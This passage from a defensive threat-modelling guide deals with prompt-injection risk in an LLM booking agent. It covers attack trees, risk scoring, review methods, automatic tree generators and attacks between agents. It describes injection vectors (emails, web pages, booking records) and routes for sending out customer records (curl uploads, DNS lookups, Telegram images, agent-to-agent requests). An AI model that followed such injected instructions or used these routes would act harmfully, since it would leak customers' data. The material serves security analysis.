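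This model can also include damage from attacks that fail. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga mention thieves who blow up a cash machine without getting the money. Similarly, an injected instruction could make the booking agent run a huge query to collect customer records, slowing the site for everyone, but leave the agent with no way to send the records out. The attack would then cause the outage in IS5 without causing IS6.

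Even when harms are distinct, their costs can't always be summed. A customer who leaves after a leak can't leave again after an outage, so the two incidents together may cost less than the sum of their separate costs. They may also cost more if the second incident puts the developer out of business. NIST's guide recommends considering whether a harm can occur at most once or repeatedly in the period. A set of customer records loses most of its secrecy the first time it leaks, so it is usually enough to multiply the cost of a leak by its probability. Outages can recur, so the analyst should multiply the cost of one by the expected number. If two outages are expected in a year at $2,000 each, the expected loss is $4,000.

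### What the weakest link leaves out

MATRA's rule of taking the highest grade within an objective and the lowest across objectives avoids the problem with shared vectors, but it also discards information. Suppose five injection vectors each have a 20% chance of working. The maximum is 20%, but if the attacker tries all five and they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. On the scale used earlier, where Moderate runs from 5% to 50%, each of these vectors is Moderate, but the five together are High.

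The minimum errs in the other direction. An injection with a probability of 0.5 and an independent exit with a probability of 0.4 succeed together with a probability of 0.2, but the minimum is 0.4. The two errors can combine in either direction:

| Ways in | Exits | Highest-then-lowest rule | Chance if all are independent and the attacker tries everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.2 | One at 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
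| Five at 0.2 | One at 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.134 |
| Five at 0.2 | Five at 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.452 |

The rule gives the same answer for three deployments whose risks differ by a factor of 11. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that it may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact. They don't mention that it can also overestimate risk, as it does in the top row.

The last column has its own weakness, because it depends on how finely the analyst divides the vectors. If an analyst splits one injection vector into five formatting tricks and gives each the original 0.2, the calculated chance rises to 0.672, although the system hasn't changed. If the tricks succeed or fail together, the combined chance is still 0.2.

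Which figure is more accurate depends on the attacker. For someone who sends one email and gives up, the highest single chance is about right. An attacker with time can try every route, and an injected instruction can tell the agent to try each exit in turn. NIST also describes "threat shifting", in which attackers respond to a new control by changing their target, timing, resources or method. A developer who closes the easiest route should therefore expect some attackers to move to the next one. The weakest-link score doesn't show that next route until the first is closed.

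### Measuring the full attack surface

For this reason, Van hamme and colleagues recommend also considering the full attack surface, the total exposure across all feasible vectors. They say this can reveal several comparable paths that create a material risk even when none stands out. However, they give no formula for total exposure, and the published scores all use the weakest link.

The simplest workable measure is a count of the vectors at each grade. It needs no probabilities, so it suits an analyst who has only MATRA's ratings. Applied to the residual likelihoods of the seven exits in the larger IS6 tree, it gives:

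| Controls | Highest grade | High exits | Moderate exits | Low exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | High | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Sandbox | High | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Sandbox, recipient list and output sanitisation | High | 2 | 0 | 5 |

The weakest-link score stays at 9 throughout, but the count shows that the controls leave only two High exits to close. These numbers are useful for comparing one tree before and after a change. They are a poor way to compare IS6 with a scenario whose vectors someone else divided differently, because the numbers depend on that division.

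Listing the most likely complete attacks gives more detail and still avoids adding up their risks. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues provide an algorithm for finding the top k attacks, where the analyst chooses k. The most likely attack is the weakest link, and the others show what attackers might try once the developer has blocked it.

If the analyst has probabilities, three formulas cover most needs:

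```
One scenario:       F = [1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)] × [1 − Π(1 − qⱼ)]
Several scenarios:  T = p × [1 − Π(1 − sₖ)]
Expected loss:      E = Σ P(harm) × cost(harm)
```

F is the chance that the scenario happens. In its formula, pᵢ is the chance that entry route i works, qⱼ is the chance that exit or action j works once the agent is following the attacker's instructions, and Π means the product over all of them. The formula requires the vectors to be independent, a requirement that Kordy and colleagues also note for simple bottom-up calculations of probability and risk. T is the chance of at least one harm when every scenario depends on the same injection, which works with probability p, and then on its own second step, which works with probability sₖ. E is the sum of the direct costs of distinct harms.

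Accidents don't need an injection, so the analyst can usually combine them with T as an independent risk. If T is 0.392 and the chance of an accidental mass cancellation is 0.1, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.608 × 0.9, or about 0.453.

When scenarios share several vectors and also enable each other, a simulation is easier than a formula:

1. For each distinct vector, decide at random whether it works this year, using its probability. Draw only once for a vector that appears in several trees.
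2. Work up the trees to find which harms occur, including any that one harm makes possible.
3. Add the direct cost of each harm once, or once per occurrence if it can recur.
4. Repeat this several thousand times.

The average cost per simulated year is the expected annual loss, and the share of simulated years with any harm is the chance of at least one harm in a year. The simulation also shows how often a year's losses exceed the business's savings, which neither figure captures. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga left trees with both probabilities and shared nodes as an open problem, but they were looking for the most damaging attack at every possible attacker budget. Simulating one fixed set of probabilities is much easier.

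### Why MATRA's scores should not be added

Risk scores are ordinal, meaning they only rank the scenarios, so an analyst without probabilities cannot add the scores instead. For example, the three scenarios that Van hamme and colleagues work through in detail score 9, 9 and 6 before controls and 3 each afterwards. The totals are 24 and 9, but this does not mean that risk fell by 62.5%.

The grades count as 1, 2 and 3, but any increasing numbers would keep the order of the grades. Suppose one deployment has a single scenario with High likelihood and High impact, and another has two scenarios with Moderate likelihood and High impact:

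| Numbers for Low, Moderate and High | One High-likelihood scenario | Two Moderate-likelihood scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 9 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| 1, 3, 9 | 81 | 27 + 27 = 54 |

The second deployment looks riskier with one set of numbers and safer with the other, so the developer's choice of deployment would depend on labels that nobody measured.

Scenarios with equal total scores can also have very different expected losses. Three scenarios that each score 3 add up to 9, the same as one scenario with the top score. If each harm costs $50,000 and the three scenarios each have a 2% chance of happening, their combined expected loss is $3,000. If the single scenario has a 60% chance, its expected loss is $30,000.

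MATRA is a semi-quantitative method, and NIST cautions that the numbers in such methods don't keep their values and meanings in other contexts. In its guide, NIST leaves each organisation to choose a rule for combining the numbers and expects it to state which rule it uses.

According to the guide, the worst-case impact of a separate risk, such as that of one system supporting a well-defined business process, normally sets an upper limit on the overall risk. This limit can fail when several risks materialise together or the same one keeps recurring, so a set of moderate risks may amount to a higher level for the organisation. If a harm can recur, the guide allows the analyst to define the repeated harm as one event and rate its cumulative impact. For the booking platform, one slow afternoon might have a Low impact, while an outage every week could have a High one.

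NIST also allows an organisation to express risk as several values instead of one. The developer could report the highest score and the number of scenarios at each level. For the three detailed scenarios, that means two at 9 and one at 6 before controls, and all three at 3 afterwards. Any probabilities or expected losses in the report should cover the same period, since a monthly chance of a leak and a yearly chance of an outage can't go into the same total.

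## Checking a finished tree and generating trees automatically

A finished attack tree can contain attacks that would fail, and it can miss attacks that would work. The formal correctness conditions cover both errors, but checking those conditions requires a mathematical model, which a small business rarely has. A reviewer can find many of these errors with the data flow diagram, a second analyst and a copy of the system.

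### Tracing leaves to flows, and flows to leaves

For each leaf, the reviewer finds on the diagram the component it uses, then the flow that carries the instructions in or the records out. The Telegram image leaf in the tree for leaked customer records (IS6) passes because the gateway sends messages to Telegram. If a leaf matches nothing on the diagram, either the tree or the diagram is wrong.

Working in the other direction reveals omissions. Every flow across a trust boundary should lead to a leaf or to a recorded reason for leaving it out. For IS6, the result might look like this:

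| Flow across a boundary | Leaf in the IS6 tree |
|---|---|
| Support email to the gateway | Injected instructions, believable request |
| Gateway to outside mailboxes | Reply to the customer, email to a new address |
| Telegram to the gateway | Typed order |
| Gateway to Telegram | Image, link |
| Web page to the browser | Instructions on a web page |
| Browser to a web server | Visit to a URL containing the data |
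| Shell to the internet | Curl upload, DNS lookup |
| Booking form to the database, then to the agent | Instructions in a booking record |
| Gateway to Anthropic | None |
| Plugin's maintainer to the plugin | None |

The last two rows need a decision. Whenever the agent looks up a booking, the gateway sends the record to Anthropic as part of the model's input. The developer may accept this, but should record the exclusion and revisit it if the agent moves to another company's model. The last row requires the branch for malicious plugin code.

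Software can do part of this tracing. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes a scanner that finds the functions a program offers to a model as tools and flags those that pass the model's text to a dangerous operation. The scanner follows data only within a single function. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) presents AgentSecGraph, which examines whether an outside input influences a sensitive operation directly, whether the program has cut the connection, or whether a validation or permission check restricts it. In these cases, an analyst could respectively keep the vector, remove it, or keep it with a low score. AgentSecGraph analysed 67 agent repositories in a total of 50.8 minutes.

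Ordinary tracing follows a value through the explicit branches of a program, but code alone doesn't show what a model will do with an email. The email can change which tool the model calls without any of its words appearing in the call. NeuroTaint, the method in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), looks for influence as well as copied text, and reports which untrusted source affected which tool call and by what path.

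### A second analyst

A second analyst should rate every vector before seeing the first analyst's ratings. The percentage of matching grades can be misleading, because two people who rate nearly everything High will often match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

```
κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Suppose each analyst rates eight of the 13 IS6 vectors High, three Moderate and two Low, and their grades match on ten vectors. Observed agreement is 77%, chance agreement is 46%, and κ is 0.58. The three mismatches are more useful than κ, because they often mean the analysts had different attacks in mind.

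*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 threats to AP2, Google's protocol for letting shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. The researchers asked eight experts to rate threats, to test whether independent raters would assign the same severity bands as they had. Matching bands alone would be weak evidence, because only eight of the 48 threats reach the High band in any version of the system. If most of the others are Medium, raters would often match by chance.

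The experts also started from a finished list, so the study doesn't show whether they would have found the same threats without it. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people found more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases (descriptions of how someone might abuse a system's functions), but the difference was not statistically significant. None of the experiments the paper reviews examined how to help people judge whether a threat is real.

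The developer can roughly estimate how many vectors are missing by asking the second analyst to list vectors independently. Suppose the first analyst finds 13, the second finds 12, and nine appear on both lists, so together they have found 16. The formula biologists use to estimate animal populations from two overlapping samples gives a total of 13 × 12 / 9, or about 17 vectors, so there is probably at least one that neither analyst found. The estimate will be too low if they used the same catalogues, because they will tend to miss the same vectors.

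### Attacking the excluded branches

The reviewer should also test some of the excluded branches by attacking a copy of the deployment that has invented customers, its own mailbox and no real passwords. The best candidates are exclusions that rest on an untested assumption and would cause serious harm if wrong. For example, an analyst may have excluded instructions in booking records on the assumption that customers can't enter free text. The reviewer could test this by creating a customer whose name contains an instruction, then asking the agent to summarise the day's bookings.

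It helps to test the path separately from the model. The reviewer first runs the harmful command by hand, with the agent's permissions. If an upload from the sandbox reaches the test server, the path exists whether or not the model would attempt it. The reviewer then uses injected text to try to get the model to run the command. Without the first test, the reviewer could mistake a model's refusal for a missing path.

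One success is enough to put a branch back in the tree, but failures are weaker evidence. If 50 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence.

Public benchmarks can't replace these tests. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) sorts attacks on language models into 24 combinations of target and technique, and finds that at least 18 have no standard test in the six public benchmarks it examined. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two benchmarks for agents, cover indirect injections that hijack tools or leak information. They offer few tests for checking an analyst's decision to exclude an outage or a false memory.

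### When to reopen a tree

A tree describes the system on one date. These changes should prompt another look:

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New tool or wider permission | Every scenario, including vectors removed earlier |
| New or updated plugin | The supplier branch, and any new text that reaches the model |
| New channel or looser pairing rule | Which threat sources can reach the agent |
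| New model | Ratings for injections and mistakes |
| Changed sandbox, network or database setting | Every vector that the old setting blocked |
| New data in the database, or a new system that depends on it | Impact ratings |
| Incident or newly published technique | Every objective that the technique could achieve |
| Second agent | All the trees, because messages create new paths |

Switching the agent to a new model usually changes the ratings but not the structure of the tree. If the agent gets a new tool, an attack that was excluded may become possible, so the reviewer has to reread the exclusions as well as the tree.

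Van hamme and colleagues point out that MATRA's levels make it easy to see where a new technique belongs. A new way to leak records through a chat message would go under "move the records out" in the three confidentiality trees, and the reviewer could leave the tree for corrupted bookings unchanged.

The developer can automate part of this by keeping a list of tools, plugin versions, permissions and settings next to the trees. A script can compare the list with the running system and report any differences.

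### ThreatForest: trees from a code repository

Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026), in *THREATFOREST*, describe a system from Amazon Web Services that builds the trees themselves. It divides the work among several language model agents:

1. A scanner agent reads the repository's files, dependencies and infrastructure definitions, and describes the application's services, login methods and data flows.
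2. A person can correct the description, and another agent asks follow-up questions.
3. A threat agent writes threats that each name an actor, an action and its consequences. A person can remove false ones or ask for missing ones.
4. For each threat, agents build a tree, match its steps to techniques in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacker behaviour, and propose mitigations.
5. Ordinary code estimates the probability of reaching each step and writes the report.

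Ordinary code checks the output between stages and sends faulty work back. It rejects steps without a valid parent, techniques attached to nonexistent steps, and threats that refer to components the scanner didn't find.

The paper is less clear about how leaves are checked. It says every leaf must refer to a real component, but the tree checks it lists cover only the links between a tree's parts. If a step mentions technology that the scanner didn't find, a later stage lowers that step's probability. Some components that weren't in the scanner's description also got past the check on threats, and references to them were among the most common defects in the finished threat statements.

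Leo and colleagues tested ThreatForest on seven sample applications: car manufacturing, identity federation, a generative AI chatbot, healthcare analytics, access management, meeting transcription and travel booking. They compared it with a single call to the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could read the same repository but had to produce everything in one output. On the quality scale, 0.5 means acceptable and 0.75 means good. The technique-mapping score is the share of matches that the raters considered defensible.

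| Average over the applications | ThreatForest | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Threat statements | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Technique mapping | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Mitigations | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Attack steps | 240 | 87 |
| Distinct techniques | 89 | About 29 |
| Time | 9.2 minutes | 6.9 minutes |
| Cost | $7.78 | $1.33 |

ThreatForest's mapping score is low because it uses a separate text-comparison model to choose the technique whose description is most similar to the attack step. In the single call, Claude named the technique from its own knowledge and was right more than twice as often. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so both approaches would probably score higher now.

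Language models also did most of the rating. Three rated each item, and a fourth could confirm or lower their scores but not raise them. On technique mapping, the three raters agreed 90% of the time, with a κ of 0.78. In a sample of the other ratings, a judge from a different model family came within one grade of the panel 97.6% of the time. Human experts could review the ratings afterwards, but the published scores don't depend on that review.

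Agreement among the raters is weak evidence that the trees are complete. The raters saw the same description of the application that ThreatForest had used, so if the scanner missed a database, they could not have noticed that attacks on it were missing. Leo and colleagues had no independent list of attacks to compare with the trees, and they did not measure how often ThreatForest invented attacks.

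ThreatForest's breadth figures also warrant caution. Its trees cover 98% of ATT&CK's broad attack stages, but this figure depends on the technique mapping, which is mostly wrong. The chatbot, the application most like an LLM agent, had 12 threats but only nine trees, so at least three threats apparently had no tree.

Human analysts judged another generator more favourably. *SynAT* (2026) describes a system that builds attack trees from online discussions. Analysts accepted 102 of its 121 trees. They rejected 13 because the same attacks were already in Huawei's security database and six because they were hard to understand. This evaluation also measures only the quality of the trees the system built, so it doesn't show whether the system missed any.

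The booking platform's developer could use an automatic generator as an inexpensive supplement to manual analysis. The developer would search its output only for vectors missing from the existing tree and check each one against the diagram. A repository scan could easily miss the live Telegram and mailbox settings, so the developer would have to supply those.

### ATAG: attack graphs from logical rules

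Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, use logical rules to generate attack graphs for applications with several agents. ATAG extends MulVAL, an established tool that derives attacks on computer networks from facts and rules. The analyst describes the application with facts such as these:

- which agents receive the user's request and which produce the final output
- which agents pass data to each other
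- which tools and outside services each agent can use
- which model each agent runs on, the model's known weaknesses, and any missing guardrails

The weaknesses come from a database that Gandhi and colleagues built, which had 44 records covering 37 model versions. One of ATAG's rules, in plain words, is:

```
Agent B can be made to misuse its access if:
    an attacker can inject instructions into agent A, and
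    A passes data to B, and
    B's model has a known weakness to malicious outside content, and
    B can reach the internet
```

The program adds a rule's conclusion to the graph only when all of the rule's conditions are true, and can then use that conclusion as a condition in another rule. If the analyst deletes the fact that B can reach the internet, this step disappears, along with any attack that depends on it. ATAG therefore checks viability automatically, whereas a MATRA analyst has to examine each combination.

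Gandhi and colleagues tested ATAG on two applications that ran on GPT-4o-mini. In a trip planner, an attacker added a link to the user's request. The first agent passed the link on, the research agent read hidden text on the linked page, and the last agent put a dangerous location in the itinerary. In an automatic email responder, an attacker used one malicious email to obtain an agent's standing instructions and another to obtain details of confidential messages. ATAG produced graphs of both attacks, but the researchers had written rules for these two scenarios, so the tests show that ATAG can represent a known attack, not that it would discover a new one.

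Missing or narrow rules leave gaps in the generated graph. In the email responder, the rules start with an injection into the agent that takes the user's request, although the attacker's instructions arrived in an email. If the analyst records that this agent now filters its input, the whole attack disappears from the graph, even though the filter wouldn't necessarily stop instructions in an email that another agent fetches. The rule for leaking data also requires the attacker to obtain the standing instructions first, because the demonstrated attack did so, but an attacker who guessed them well could skip that step.

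Missing facts have the same effect. If the database has no record for an agent's model, ATAG finds no weakness in that model and derives no attack through it. Even a spelling mistake can remove an attack. The research agent's name appears in two forms in the published facts for the trip planner, probably to save space, but the program would treat the two forms as different agents.

A guardrail can also remove an attack from the graph that ATAG generates. The analyst can work around this by running ATAG twice, once with the real guardrails and once with all of them marked as missing. Any attack that appears only in the second graph is blocked by guardrails and belongs in the tree with a low score.

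### Testing generators against known attacks

Measuring completeness requires a list of attacks that the generator hasn't seen. Stevanovic and Wachter (2026), in *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting*, used a near equivalent, 54 web hacking exercises with known solutions. They used language models to help write rules for MulVAL, and security scanners to supply the facts.

All 54 exercises produced a graph in which the attacker reached a goal, but in 24 of them no path used any weakness from the known solution. On average, the graphs covered 53.7% of the required weaknesses, and 83.9% of the paths were unrelated to them. Some of those paths may be real alternatives, so the last figure could overstate the errors. Even so, reviewers can be given a graph that looks finished and leads to the right harm but omits the attack that works.

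In *GARAGE*, Pi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested language models on four documented attacks on cars. They removed each attack from the system's reference material and hid the car's make and model, then asked for an attack graph. The proprietary models averaged 59 out of 100 for feasible attack paths, and the open-weight models 39.2. The graphs included 95% of the ways in and 98.8% of the final effects on the car, but only 15% of the steps in which the attacker ran code. Those steps often depended on details of one manufacturer's software.

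These scores have two weaknesses. The judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, was also one of the tested models and had the highest average. The scores also barely changed without the reference material, so the models may have remembered some of these published attacks from training. Even so, the pattern suggests that analysts can use a model to propose entry points and harms, and that their own effort matters most in checking the steps between them against the real system.

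### Systems with several agents

Van hamme and colleagues have demonstrated MATRA only on a single agent, and expect that systems of several agents may need extensions to show how an attack spreads. Suppose the booking developer divides the work between two agents. The mail agent reads support email and can't query the database. The records agent can query the database and never reads email. If an analyst draws a separate tree for each agent, IS6 seems impossible for both, because one has no access to the records and the attacker can't write to the other. The attack appears only when the analyst considers them together:

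```
Customer records leak through two agents (SAND)
    1. A support email manipulates the mail agent
    2. The mail agent asks the records agent for other customers' bookings
    3. The records agent sends them back
    4. The mail agent sends them to the attacker
```

The records agent may have little reason to doubt the request. *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* (2026) examines Google's protocol for messages between agents, which can verify who sent a message but doesn't check its content. The receiving agent may treat the text as if a person wrote it. *When Child Inherits* (2026) discusses evidence that malicious requests from another agent can succeed even against models that resist the same injection when it arrives directly. The analyst therefore needs to test the message between agents separately instead of reusing the rating for an injected email.

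*Agent2Agent Threats* also provides a way to find such paths. It represents the system as a graph of actors and data stores, connected by four actions: reading, writing, starting a conversation and replying. A "poison path" carries the malicious content towards its target, and a "trigger path" causes the target to read it. In the booking system, a false note in shared memory does nothing until an ordinary request leads the records agent to open it. The accompanying software searches for both kinds of path automatically, but it treats every connection as equally easy to exploit, so the analyst still has to rate the paths it finds. It also can't model agents that join while the system is running.

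Messages between agents are also an attack surface. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-agent security, describes attacks that intercept or rewrite messages without compromising the models at either end. It also notes that malicious influence can remain in the system after someone removes its original source. The analyst should therefore include the channel between the agents as a possible entry point and note where each message is stored.

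Shared tools can connect agents that never exchange messages. In one design that Aviv and colleagues analyse, the shopper's agent and the merchant's agent use the same tool server, so an attacker who controls the server can influence both sides of a purchase. A threat's score can also depend on the number of agents. Aviv and colleagues rate the reuse of an old payment authorisation at 6.3 out of 10 with one agent on each side, and 6.7 when several agents can reuse it at once. They recommend analysing threats for each architecture, because a list organised by agent role would miss such differences.

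The number of possible routes grows quickly as agents are added. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) describes each agent by its role, its permitted tools and the other agents that may message it, and tests a system of six agents. If all six could message each other freely, a message could take 65 routes from one agent to another without passing through any agent twice. If one agent were a coordinator and the other five could communicate only through it, there would be one route between any two of those five, and ordinary software at the coordinator could check every request. For the booking system, that software could let the mail agent request only the bookings of the customer whose email it is answering.
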